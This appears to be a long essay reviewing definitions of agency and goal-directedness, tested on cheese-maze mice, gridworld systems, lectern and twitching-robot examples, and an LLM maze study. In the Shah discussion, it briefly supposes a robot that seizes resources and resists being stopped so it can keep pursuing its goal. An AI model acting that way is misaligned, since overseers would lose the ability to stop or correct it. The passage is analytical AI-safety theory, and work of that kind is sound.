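This is suggestive, but I would not rely on it heavily, because the real grid accounted for the model's moves slightly better overall than the recovered map did, at about 87% against 82.5%. The researchers also tried replacing activations with ones from a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them in a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but replacing them in every layer at once did change it at some positions in the text. Probes can therefore recover a map from the activations,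 but nobody has yet shown that the model uses that map to choose its moves.

The project still has not reached the kind of verdict the four test systems require. Arghal and colleagues describe an early run in which the model's chosen moves would have sent it back and forth between two squares forever, and they ask how close to optimal a system has to be to count as goal-directed. More runs can't answer that question, because it is about the definition.

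### What an extreme case can isolate

The Telos researchers also had to simplify. They tried hiding parts of the grid until the model came near them, but GPT-OSS-20B kept backtracking and walking into known dead ends, and so did GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time. It was hard to tell whether the models lacked the ability or the goal, so the researchers left partly hidden grids to future work and used only grids the model could see in full.

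A defender of extreme cases can say that Blockhead is the same kind of simplification taken further. Physicists study frictionless planes, which nobody can make, because they isolate the effect of gravity. Blockhead keeps the behaviour of an intelligent speaker and removes almost all the computation behind it. A reader can check in minutes whether a definition depends on more than behaviour by comparing how it applies to Blockhead and to the speaker. Comparing two real language models would not settle this because they differ in too many ways at once, and Project Telos needed 3,000 runs for its first behavioural test alone.

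A frictionless plane is useful in physics because real planes behave more like it as they get smoother. Nothing similar guarantees that a definition that is right about stones will be nearly right about language models. A researcher could tune a definition until it handled every extreme case and still find that it failed on every real system.

The repaired definition from the cheese maze already does this in part, because it requires an agent to do as well as possible. Under that definition, GPT-OSS-20B in Project Telos would be an agent on open floors, where every move was optimal, but not in the mazes.

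A definition can also be too hard to apply. Xu and Rivera, in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, write that the most rigorous definitions of goal-directedness are difficult to compute in real-world settings. MacDermott and colleagues give algorithms for computing MEG but describe their experiments as preliminary. A researcher whose definition survives the extreme cases therefore still has to try it on something like GPT-OSS-20B. If the definition counts a stone as an agent, she can fix that first, without doing the 3,000 runs.

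## The view that agency depends on who is describing the system

Some researchers hold that a system is an agent only relative to an observer, to the extent that the observer predicts it better by assuming that it pursues a goal. A thermostat might be an agent for the person who lives with it but not for the engineer who built it. These researchers reject an assumption shared by those who test definitions on stones and those who test them on language models, that a verdict on whether a system is an agent can be right or wrong.

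The view grew out of the intentional stance. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described three strategies for predicting a system's behaviour. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up. The design stance ignores those details and relies on the assumption that the system will behave as it was designed to, which is how most people predict what an alarm clock will do. The intentional stance involves treating the system as rational, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicting that it will act on them. Dennett applied this strategy to people, clams and chess computers, and even to lightning "looking for" the best way to the ground. It does not work for everything, since saying that a lectern "wants" to stay put predicts only what the observer already knew. *Precis of the intentional stance* (Dennett, 1988) counts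 any system that the strategy predicts and explains as an intentional system, "whatever its innards", so the definition is behavioural.

For Dennett, anyone is free to take the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact, so agency does not depend only on the observer. He imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords. They might never need to think of the broker as wanting anything. But countless different movements and sounds would count as ordering 500 shares of General Motors, and all of them would have much the same effect on the market. Martians who didn't see this would miss a real pattern.

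### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison between stances into a calculation. An observer watches a system's inputs and outputs and considers describing it as a device or as an agent. A device follows a rule that leads directly from what has happened so far to an output, while an agent chooses outputs that serve some goal, with occasional mistakes.

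The observer doesn't know which device or which agent the system might be, so they average over many of each, giving more weight to the ones that seemed more plausible beforehand. Each average is called a mixture, and it assigns a probability to any sequence of outputs. Call the probabilities of the outputs that actually occurred *M*<sub>device</sub> and *M*<sub>agent</sub>. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

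P(agent) = *M*<sub>agent</sub> / (*M*<sub>agent</sub> + *M*<sub>device</sub>)

A mixture that covers many possible behaviours gives each one little probability. A simple description therefore does better than a flexible one that fits equally well.

The cheese maze is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose an observer watches a mouse ten times, with the cheese five times on each side. The device mixture contains every two-line table of probabilities, one line for each position of the cheese, all weighted equally. The agent mixture has one goal, getting the cheese, and every error rate from 0 to 1, also weighted equally. The formulas in Orseau and colleagues then give these results:

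| Mouse | *M*<sub>device</sub> | *M*<sub>agent</sub> | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards | 1/36 | 1/11 | 77% |
| Away | 1/36 | 1/11 | 77% |
| Always left | 1/36 | 1/2,772 | 1% |
| Random, three lefts out of five on each side | 1/3,600 | 1/2,772 | 56% |

The "towards" mouse counts as an agent because a single goal is a shorter description of it than a two-line table. A card with the same rule would get the same score. The constant policy counts as a device, as most people would want.

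The "away" mouse scores as a cheese-seeker with an error rate close to 100%, which suggests that the observer should have allowed only lower error rates or included avoiding cheese as a goal. The random mouse scores as slightly more likely to be an agent than a device. This is because an agent that errs half the time behaves exactly like a fair coin, and the agent mixture averages over only one error rate, while the device mixture averages over two separate probabilities. But neither description is good, because a fair coin would give this sequence a probability of 1/1,024, higher than either mixture does.

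### The results in the gridworld

Orseau and colleagues ran their own tests in a larger grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The system, a yellow triangle, could move up, down, left or right, and the experimenter chose its path.

A device in this world reacts only to its own last move and the kind of cell in front of it. There are four possible moves and six kinds of cell (a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons), so a device is a table with 24 lines, one for each context. There are more than 10<sup>14</sup> deterministic tables of this kind. The device mixture averages over every way of assigning probabilities to the four moves in each context. An agent tries to reach one of the four balloons by a shortest route, and at each step has probability ε of making a suboptimal move. The agent mixture averages over the four balloons and over all values of ε.

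Each result below is a negative log likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture gave to the moves. Results are in nats, and lower is better. A mixture that scores one nat lower than another gave the moves about 2.7 times the probability.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
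| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device |

Circling is close to a constant policy. The moves change, but the system turns the same way at every step, whatever is in front of it. If the experimenter had recorded turns instead of compass directions, the same path would have come from a constant policy. A device description is short because a tight square loop uses only four of the 24 contexts. If the system used each of them six or seven times, the description would take about 18.1 nats, close to the reported figure. The agent description takes 37.48 nats, more than the 34.7 an observer would need if they treated each move as the roll of a fair four-sided die.

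Wall-following is a small lookup table that stores an action for each combination of last move and cell in front, whereas the lookup tables described earlier store one for each whole history. The system repeats its last move, except in the four entries with a wall in front, where it turns. The table describes the path so briefly that little is left to explain by saying, as an onlooker might, that the system wants to avoid walls.

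A table is not necessarily a device, though. Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play well by reacting to the position without searching ahead. A mechanical description would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. They consider a thermostat a borderline case because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple.

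The walk to the magenta balloon favours the agent description by 6.85 nats, or odds of about 940 to 1. The detour to the blue balloon shows that an agent doesn't have to be efficient. The system took almost twice as many steps as it needed, but few tables would have got it to the balloon at all.

The random path gave a posterior probability of 0.92 that the system was a device, but this figure only compares two bad descriptions. A fair four-sided die would have given the path a negative log-probability of 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6 nats, lower than under either description. If the observer had included the die as a third description, with equal prior odds on all three, it would have received about 95% of the posterior probability. The path shows why neither mixture did well. When the system had just moved down and the cell in front was empty, it went up twice, down twice, left three times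 and right eight times, so the context was little help in predicting the next move. The best-fitting agent had an ε of about 0.6, so it moved away from its supposed goal more often than towards it.

### How the observer's choices change the answer

In another test, the system headed for one balloon but turned before reaching it and went to the green one. The negative log probability of this path was 64.49 nats under the device mixture. It was 92.14 under the ordinary agent mixture, because a system pursuing a single balloon throughout would have had to make many mistakes to follow this path. On this comparison the system is a device. Orseau and colleagues then used a mixture of agents that can change their goal, with a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*. The agent figure fell to 30.30, which made the system an agent by a wide margin. The classification of the same path changed because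 the observer's idea of what an agent might do had changed.

The result also depends on how many goals the observer considers. The observer gave each of the four balloons a weight of a quarter. An observer who spread the weight evenly over 1,000 goals, none of the new ones any better at explaining the path, would need about 5.5 nats more to describe the walk to the magenta balloon, which would reduce the agent description's lead to about 1.3 nats. With 4,000 goals, the observer would narrowly classify the system as a device. A longer run of purposeful behaviour would restore the lead, so this problem is worst for short observations.

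Adding a single goal can change whether the observer classifies a system as an agent. Suppose the observer adds a fifth goal that values every outcome equally, and an agent with this goal chooses each move with equal probability. The negative log-probability of the random path under the agent mixture would then be about 140.2 nats, and P(agent) would rise from 0.08 to about 0.8. The same indifferent utility function let the random mouse satisfy the student's definition in the first section.

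Orseau and colleagues also describe an ideal version of the method that avoids hand-picked lists. Its device mixture contains every computer program and gives each a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, where ℓ is the program's length in bits and depends on the choice of programming language. One of these programs is an interpreter that can compute what to do for any goal. Every agent is therefore also a device, consisting of the interpreter and a goal, so the agent description can never outscore the device description by more than the interpreter's length in bits.

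One remedy is to penalise programs that take a long time to run, which penalises a device for planning. But the agent mixture still plans without penalty, so now almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on goals, for example a weight of 2<sup>−2ℓ</sup> instead of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. This is reasonable, but no system's behaviour determines that the extra factor should be 2.

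Simon McGregor, a co-author of *Agents and Devices*, later helped prove a result that makes the dependence on priors hard to avoid. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) considers every way of attributing a goal and beliefs to a system. An attribution is permissible if the system's policy would be the best one given that goal and those beliefs. The paper proves that every deterministic policy is the only best policy under some attribution, because one can always suppose the system believes that any departure from what it actually does would permanently ruin its chances of achieving the goal. A policy that involves chance is never the only best one, because it mixes deterministic policies that would do equally well.

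McGregor and colleagues call this a kind of "no-go theorem" and present it as a challenge for the approach in *Agents and Devices*. If every deterministic policy is optimal for something, optimal behaviour cannot distinguish agents from other systems. An observer can still separate them by treating some attributions as less likely than others, as the weights in a mixture do. The theorem allows this, but the distinction then depends almost entirely on the weights. McGregor and colleagues say that their framework cannot yet rank attributions, and they doubt that the belief used in the proof would ever help to explain a real agent.

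Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, check whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with its having beliefs and acting optimally on them. Their test doesn't compare predictions or require prior odds between agents and devices, but it gives a yes or no for each proposed interpretation, not a probability that the system is an agent.

### Boundaries, causes, goals and adaptation

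Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument for the relative view in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from a common account on which an agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that, for each property, someone has to make a choice before deciding whether a system has it. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

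The observer's most obvious choice is where to draw the boundary between the agent and its environment. A person's stick can count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, when a learning program processes its observations with a neural network, one observer might treat the whole network as the agent, while another might treat only the last few layers as the agent and the rest as part of the environment. Some standard quantities, including the program's best policy, depend on this choice.

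An observer needs a causal model to decide whether a system is the source of its actions. For example, a bird causes its own wings to flap, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball doesn't cause its own fall in any interesting sense. Abel and colleagues argue that the verdict depends on which variables the model includes. Similarly, when MacDermott and colleagues applied Kenton and colleagues' definition to the mouse, the verdict depended on how the causal diagram was drawn.

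The argument about goals uses the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°. Its policy is constant, and an observer can describe 20° as its goal. The observer could likewise say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss these goals as meaningless, the observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or a requirement that the goal be useful for prediction.

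Whether a system adapts also depends on how one describes it. A policy that takes different actions in different states adapts if any change in output counts, but not if one regards the whole policy as a fixed function from states to actions. On the second reading, the mouse that goes towards the cheese is as rigid as the mouse that always goes left.

These examples show convincingly that whether a system counts as an agent depends on choices, but they are weaker support for the claim that those choices are arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another and have good reasons to prefer certain frames for certain problems. Abel and colleagues have no equivalent rule for agency. They describe their argument as purely philosophical, leave the mathematical definition of a frame to later work, and treat how to choose a frame as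 an open question.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this view makes agency a property of a perspective and not of the system. They propose a structural condition. A Class I system reacts to its input without memory. A Class II system can transform its input in more complicated ways and may have memory, but its rule stays fixed. In a Class III system, the rule changes as a result of what the system has done. They argue that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. A constant policy, a lookup table and a stone would all fail, because none of them changes its own rule.

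The condition still depends partly on the observer. Kagan and colleagues list classical on/off thermostats as an example of Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats as an example of Class II, although bang-bang thermostats also switch fully on or off. The difference may be whether one models the thermostat's memory of its last setting. A similar problem arises at the boundary of Class III. If a system adjusts a number that controls its responses, one engineer might say that its rule has changed, while another might treat the number as part of the system's memory and say that a larger, fixed rule has updated it. Engineers could agree on a convention, but the convention would then be part of the frame.

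### Which cheese, and whose mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard reach a similar conclusion to Abel and colleagues by considering exactly what a system's goal is. Even if everyone agrees that a mouse is after cheese, it could want this piece or any piece, and it could want to eat it now or keep it for later. It might only be trying to stop being hungry. It might also have learned to look for something yellow, with no representation of cheese at all. These different goals all lead to the same moves in the original maze.

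Some of these questions have answers that don't depend on the observer. An experimenter could replace the cheese with a yellow block, or offer a different cheese, and see what the mouse does. There are too many possible goals to test them all, but this ordinary limit on evidence doesn't show that there is no fact about whether the mouse would chase a yellow block.

In another of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese. The mouse ends up in the black hole whichever way it moves, so moving at random looks the same as pursuing the black hole optimally. Rajcic and Søgaard say that MEG may exclude this case, as it may exclude the stone, but that this depends on how one formalises the situation, since one could also model the mouse's moves as leading to different states that are equally good.

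Another example has two mice in the grid, each able to respond to the other. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. That depends on what the first mouse expects the second to do. The usual causal diagrams for a single agent don't allow this circular dependence, and the game-theoretic methods that do allow it quickly require too much computation.

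Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They still see some use in such measures, but want researchers to state the assumptions behind them. For safety work, they would prefer to run AI systems in realistic simulations and observe patterns such as persistence, without first deciding which goals the systems have. This avoids some disputes about definitions, though researchers would still have to decide what counts as persistence and which activities to look for it in.

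### What a failed test can show

If no verdict is simply correct, a failed test can show that the observer chose a poor prior or poor classes of description, but not that the definition is false in the usual sense. The system that changed its goal was classified as a device because the class of agents included none that could change goals. The random mouse was classified as an agent because neither class contained a good description of a coin flip. The "away" mouse was classified as cheese-seeking because the prior gave as much weight to agents with a 100% error rate as to competent ones.

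This answer could protect any definition from counterexamples. Someone who wants a circling system to count as an agent could add the goal of turning right to the prior, and anyone who disagrees could remove it. Each could then blame the other's prior. The relative view needs some way to judge one observer better than another, because otherwise the four test systems couldn't provide evidence for or against it.

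Predictive success provides a shared standard for comparing observers' descriptions. Two observers can write down their mixtures in advance, watch the same new paths, and add up their log loss in nats. On 100 random steps, both mixtures in *Agents and Devices* predict worse than a fair die, regardless of who is observing. Dennett also regarded predictive success as objective. The comparison is fair only if the new paths resemble the ones the observers care about. An observer who has seen only circling and wall-following systems could predict very well without any agents in the mixture.

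On this view, anyone running the check would therefore record the observer along with the verdict. Instead of "the circling system is a device", they would write "the circling system is a device for an observer who expects agents to head for one of four balloons". If that verdict still seemed wrong, they would change the observer and test again on paths not used in making the change. But if P(agent) would stay the same whatever the system did, the method is vacuous for every observer, and no choice of prior odds will fix it.

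Ngo's worry about relying on past behaviour also applies to observers. Two observers may predict a system equally well in every test, one treating it as a device and the other as an agent, and then disagree completely about what it will do in a situation new to both. A developer who has to decide beforehand whether to release the system needs some other reason to trust one of them, such as evidence about how the system works inside.

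## Constant policies

A lectern's behaviour is constant because it never does anything. In *True Believers*, Dennett supposes that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would not move, so the supposition correctly predicts what the lectern does. Dennett recognised that if this were enough to make the lectern a believer, everything would be a believer.

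He answered that the prediction is worthless, because he had chosen the belief and the desire to fit what everybody already knew the lectern would do. By contrast, the prediction that a chess computer will leave your knight alone because it wants to keep its rook could fail, and often there is no other practical way to predict its move.

Dennett's discussion of thermostats helps explain why the lectern was so easy to fit. A simple thermostat's control mechanism could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that its internal states are about heat. Far fewer interpretations fit if an engineer gives the thermostat more ways to find out the temperature and more things to do about it, such as choosing the fuel and checking the weather stripping. A constant policy's action, by contrast, doesn't depend on anything, so its behaviour fits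 every goal that the action serves. The lectern's behaviour, for example, fits both the goal of guarding its patch of floor and the goal of hiding from the audience.

### A goal for every policy

In 2018 Rohin Shah used a similar example against an argument about AI risk. The argument was that a very intelligent AI would have to look like an expected utility maximiser, because otherwise people could exploit its inconsistent choices, and that such maximisers are dangerous. Shah described a robot that just twitches, which maximises expected utility perfectly even though it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

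The proof is the trick that defeated the student's definition of an agent, written as a formula. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* the next action, and define

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the robot would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

The robot collects 1 at every step, and no other policy can collect more. The definition does not refer to twitching, so it works for any deterministic policy.

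This construction can fail when the machine's actions affect how long it runs, as someone who used it in an earlier paper pointed out. Suppose a machine that always twitches left will shut down after three steps, but a single twitch to the right at the start would keep it running for 100. Always twitching left gets a total reward of 3, while twitching right once and then left 99 times gets 99, so "always left" is no longer the best policy. Giving no reward after the first departure from "always left" fixes this, because any policy that departs then gets at most 2. Shah had assumed that the machine runs forever, in which case either version works.

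This tailor-made utility function differs from a desire to twitch as much as possible. A commenter warned that a robot with that desire could be a threat, because it might seize resources to make sure it never broke down. Shah agreed, but the robot in the example does nothing to protect itself. If it breaks down on Tuesday, the tailor-made function must have assigned 1 to that. Both goals fit the same twitches until something threatens to stop the robot, when only a robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would resist.

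Shah later pictured the robot as a random number generator wired to motors, which would make it a random system, but the robot discussed here makes the same twitch every time.

Machine learning researchers had already met an even simpler trick. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an expert's behaviour and tries to recover the reward function behind it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the condition as

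(*P*<sub>a</sub> − *P*<sub>π</sub>)(*I* − γ*P*<sub>π</sub>)<sup>−1</sup> *R* ≤ 0, for every action *a*

*R* lists the reward in each state, γ is the discount factor, and *I* is the identity matrix. *P*<sub>a</sub> holds the probabilities of moving between states when the system takes action *a*, and *P*<sub>π</sub> holds those probabilities under the observed policy. The condition means the system could never gain by switching to another action for one step. If *R* is zero everywhere, the left side is zero whatever the policy, so every policy is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes such reward functions as "just silly".

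Ng and Russell addressed this by choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, whose margin is zero, but it doesn't exclude a reward tailored to the policy. For the mouse in the cheese maze that always goes left, a reward for being on the left gives a wide margin, so someone using the method could easily conclude that the mouse likes the left.

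Whether a policy is constant depends on how the actions are labelled. The slides also simplify the problem before solving it, by renumbering the actions in each state so that the observed policy always takes action 1. In the maze, this amounts to calling the moves "towards" and "away" instead of "left" and "right". The mouse that seeks the cheese then takes the same action every time, and the mouse that always goes left has a policy that varies. A definition that rejected policies merely for being constant would therefore give different answers if the actions were relabelled.

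### Restricting the goal

In a review of Shah's argument, Kosoy agreed that maximising expected utility is an empty requirement unless something constrains the utility function. But Kosoy thought Shah had refuted a claim Yudkowsky never made. Kosoy read Yudkowsky as claiming only that if an agent is goal-directed, then expected utility is the right mathematical model for it. Kosoy concluded that theorists should look for better assumptions rather than give up on goal-directedness.

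An obvious constraint is to limit the length of the utility function, because tailor-made utility functions tend to be long. This excludes a robot whose twitches follow a long, irregular pattern, but not one that makes the same twitch forever, because "twitch left as often as possible" is one of the shortest goals anyone could write down. Kosoy's own measure of goal-directed intelligence avoids this problem by also accounting for how short the robot's program is.

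One commenter suggested requiring utility to depend only on the state of the world. Shah's construction then no longer works, provided the world keeps no record of the robot's actions. Shah replied that someone would first have to explain why an AI should care about states of the world. There may be good reasons to expect this, such as people wanting systems that pursue goals, but they don't follow from theorems about consistent choice. Shah meant the construction only to show that the argument needs one of these reasons.

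Yudkowsky argued that training grades a system on later outcomes, so it would weed out a system that preferred to run in circles. Another commenter accepted the argument as valid but wanted people to state the assumption openly, since it isn't always true. The commenter imagined a class of teenagers with a pretend stock market who care only about making the prices show their favourite numbers, and who would therefore leave easy profits untaken throughout the market. Someone else answered that these teenagers would soon run out of money, and that traders who behaved consistently would then dominate the market.

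Under Alex Turner's theorems on power-seeking, the robot's goal also counts as unusual. The theorems show that, for a randomly drawn reward function, the best policy usually keeps many options open if the system gives enough weight to the distant future. Some reward functions make twitching optimal, but most don't.

These arguments are about which systems people are likely to build and which are likely to survive. They don't settle what to say about a twitching robot that already exists, which someone checking a definition needs to know.

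### Comparing the goal with a simpler description

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's logic but proposed a different condition, under which a system is goal-directed if the most efficient way to predict it is to model it as maximising expected utility.

A program that predicts the twitching robot could simply print "twitch" repeatedly. It could also model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible twitch, and pick the one that maximises the tailor-made utility function. The second program would be longer and would predict nothing extra. A more complicated pattern of twitches would lengthen the first program, but Fernandez expected the second always to be longer. A chess program is different because it is usually quicker to predict its next move by asking what you would do if you were trying to win than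 by computing it by hand from the source code.

This brings Dennett's answer about the lectern closer to a calculation, and it gives the verdict most people want for the robot. The result depends on the choice of programming language, but Fernandez points out that changing the language shifts the comparison by at most a fixed amount. That limit is reassuring for a system with a long description, but a constant policy's description is so short that the fixed amount could exceed the whole difference between the two programs.

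Shah objected that the condition is too broad to support arguments about risk. Many people without technical training, including some of Shah's relatives, predict their laptops best by treating them as if they wanted things, but they needn't worry that the laptops will take over the world. The reply was that a definition of agency should also cover mice, which aren't dangerous either, and that danger increases with the power of the optimiser in one's best model. This is a good defence of the condition as a definition of agency, but it also implies that meeting the condition is weak evidence of danger.

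Another commenter doubted that the condition would help anyone evaluate a design for an advanced AI. A researcher would have to work out how the system behaves to find out whether the maximiser model predicts it best, and could then check directly whether the system deceives people.

### Looking inside the twitcher

Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued that a system can look consistent from outside without being consistent. Grace's example is two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying sitting there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars stay parked for now, but the second couple will probably settle their argument and drive off.

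The same could be true of a creature that twitches on the ground. If it twitches because its preferences conflict, and it can notice and correct the conflict, its behaviour will change. Grace also imagines a shopping assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and again has no morning classes. The assistant might have wanted that sequence, but if it prefers money to nothing, it has a reason to change.

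Grace expects changes of this kind to make systems more goal-directed on average. A creature that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to come to want some particular sequence of balls. Few would come to want to twitch in one exact pattern. The pressure may be weak, since people still choose inconsistently between gambles in the Allais paradox.

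Grace's argument implies nothing about the mouse that always goes left until someone specifies what is going on inside it. Grace notes that arguments about consistency may not apply to a creature without anything like preferences. In a later exchange with Shah, Grace guessed that the pressure probably disappears for systems with no goal-directedness, and the two largely agreed. Consistency can strengthen weak goals, but those goals have to come from something else.

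Ngo objected that nobody had explained what these inner preferences were. In a footnote, Grace tentatively identified them by their tendency to produce actions that favour some outcomes over others, which again describes behaviour. Ngo compared utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when the points run out. People could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer too much damage, but a doctor would not get far by trying to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible. Another commenter thought theorems about health points would still be a big advance if they told doctors how to prioritise patients. Ngo accepted that use but thought designing an AI was more like designing a liver.

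Ngo wanted a definition based on how a system thinks. One version lists six traits, each a matter of degree: understanding that it is part of the world, considering many plans, choosing between them by their consequences, caring about large scales, being internally unified, and adapting its plans when circumstances change. A motor that always turns the same way has none of these. A system that compares many plans and always decides to turn that way could have several, so the definition can separate two systems that behave identically. But it is harder to apply, because deciding whether a neural network "considers a plan" raises much the same difficulty that Ngo found in a rival definition. That definition required an "explicitly represented" objective, and Ngo objected that it isn't clear what a human brain represents explicitly.

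### MEG for the mouse that always goes left

MEG ignores the mouse's internals and requires a goal to be specified in advance. Given a utility function *U*, the calculation starts with a set of model policies, one for each achievable level of expected utility. Each is the most random policy that achieves exactly that level. The models therefore range from the worst possible performance to the best, and each assumes as little as possible about the mouse beyond how well it performs.

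MEG then takes the model that best predicts the mouse's actual policy, π, and measures how much better it does than guessing blindly:

MEG<sub>U</sub>(π) = max<sub>π′</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[ Σ<sub>D</sub> ( log π′(*D* | Pa<sub>D</sub>) − log(1/|dom(*D*)|) ) ]

Here π′ ranges over the model policies, *D* ranges over the mouse's decisions, and Pa<sub>D</sub> is what the mouse has observed when it makes decision *D*. |dom(*D*)| is the number of available actions, and E<sub>π</sub> averages over what the mouse actually does. The maze has one decision with two options, so a blind guess has a log-probability of log(1/2), or about −0.69.

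Suppose the goal is to get the cheese. Each model mouse goes towards the cheese with some probability *p*. The mouse that always goes left moves towards the cheese half the time and away from it half the time, so a model's average log-probability is

½ log *p* + ½ log(1 − *p*)

This is highest when *p* is 1/2, where it equals −0.69, so the best model of this mouse as a cheese-seeker is one that moves at random. The score is −0.69 − (−0.69) = 0.

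Now suppose the goal is to be on the left. Each model mouse goes left with some probability *q*, wherever the cheese is, and its average log-probability is log *q*. This reaches its highest value, 0, when *q* is 1. The score is therefore 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, or log 2. This is the maximum in this maze, and the policy gets it because it is the only optimal policy for that goal.

MacDermott and colleagues calculate the score of a mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The model that best predicts the mouse also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and its average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50. The mouse therefore scores 0.19 for getting the cheese.

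| Mouse | Goal: get the cheese | Goal: be on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Towards the cheese with probability 0.8 | 0.19 | 0 |

If a researcher may pick whichever goal gives each mouse its highest score, the mouse that always goes left scores more than three times as high as the mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Most people would rank them the other way round. The main mistake that constant policies expose is that the definition lets someone choose any goal after seeing the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that, without a restriction on the goal, "all (deterministic) policies have maximal goal-directedness with respect to their own actions". For the same reason, they say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

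Choosing target variables that leave out the actions takes care, because a feature of the world can also record an action. In this maze, "being on the left" records the mouse's move exactly. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a decision influences a later outcome only through certain variables, the score for those variables is at least as high as the score for the outcome. In the maze, the cheese's position and the mouse's final position together determine whether the mouse eats. If the target is that pair of variables instead of the cheese alone, the score of the mouse that always goes left rises from 0 to 0.69.

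Even the score of 0 for getting the cheese depends on which actions the researcher lists. If the mouse could also move up or down, where there is never any cheese, a mouse that always goes left would still eat half the time, but a mouse moving at random would eat only a quarter of the time. The best model then goes towards the cheese with probability 1/2 and divides the rest equally among the other three moves. Its average log-probability is about −1.24, compared with −1.39 for a blind guess, so the mouse that always goes left now scores about 0.14 for getting the cheese, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

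### Agents that should repeat themselves

Requiring that an agent's actions vary would exclude the twitching robot, but it would also wrongly exclude competent agents that have good reason to keep doing the same thing. Dennett's clam holds its shell shut while it believes there is danger, and the couple in Grace's example stay parked because they like it there.

Suppose the cheese in the maze is always on the left. A mouse that wants the cheese goes left every time, and so does a mouse that can't turn right. MEG gives both the maximum score for getting the cheese, because going left is the only optimal policy. Both probably fail Fernandez's condition, because a program that prints "left" predicts either mouse. So MEG counts the mouse that can't turn right as a cheese-seeker, Fernandez's condition probably misses the mouse that wants the cheese, and neither method distinguishes the two by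 their behavior in this maze.

Moving the cheese to the right would identify the mouse that wants it, because that mouse would follow the cheese. This would show that its policy had only looked constant because the cheese had stayed in one place. MacDermott and colleagues similarly propose studying how a system behaves under interventions, to distinguish its true goals from others that fit its usual behaviour.

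An agent that wants to be on the left is harder to recognise, because going left serves its goal wherever the cheese is. A researcher could block the direct route and leave a longer one open. An agent able to plan would take the longer route, while a machine that could only push left would keep pushing against the barrier. If no such change distinguished the two, the only evidence that could do so would be the mouse's internal workings.

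MacDermott and colleagues treat MEG as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. So although a good behavioural definition should yield no evidence that the mouse that always goes left is after the cheese, it doesn't have to prove that the mouse wants nothing.

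## Random policies

Requiring an agent's actions to vary excludes the twitching robot, but not a mouse that tosses a coin before each move. This mouse's actions vary as much as any mouse's could, yet it has no goal. It still gets the cheese half the time, so it is a good test of whether lucky successes raise a system's score under a definition, and of what level of performance scores zero.

### Luck and the zero point

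*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes a measure of success that ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst. If *p* is the probability that random selection would produce an outcome at least as good as the one that occurred, the score is log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits. A result that random selection would match or beat one time in a million scores about 20 bits.

In the cheese maze, random selection produces cheese half the time, so eating the cheese scores 1 bit and missing it scores 0. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit, while a mouse that tosses a coin averages half a bit. With a large number of equally likely outcomes, random selection averages about 1.4 bits. The measure scores outcomes relative to chance but assigns zero to the worst outcome, so a random policy scores above zero on average unless someone subtracts the score expected from chance.

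Even a high score can be evidence against an optimiser. A commenter gave the example of an observer who knows that any optimiser would reach at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result then counts against an optimiser, although a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

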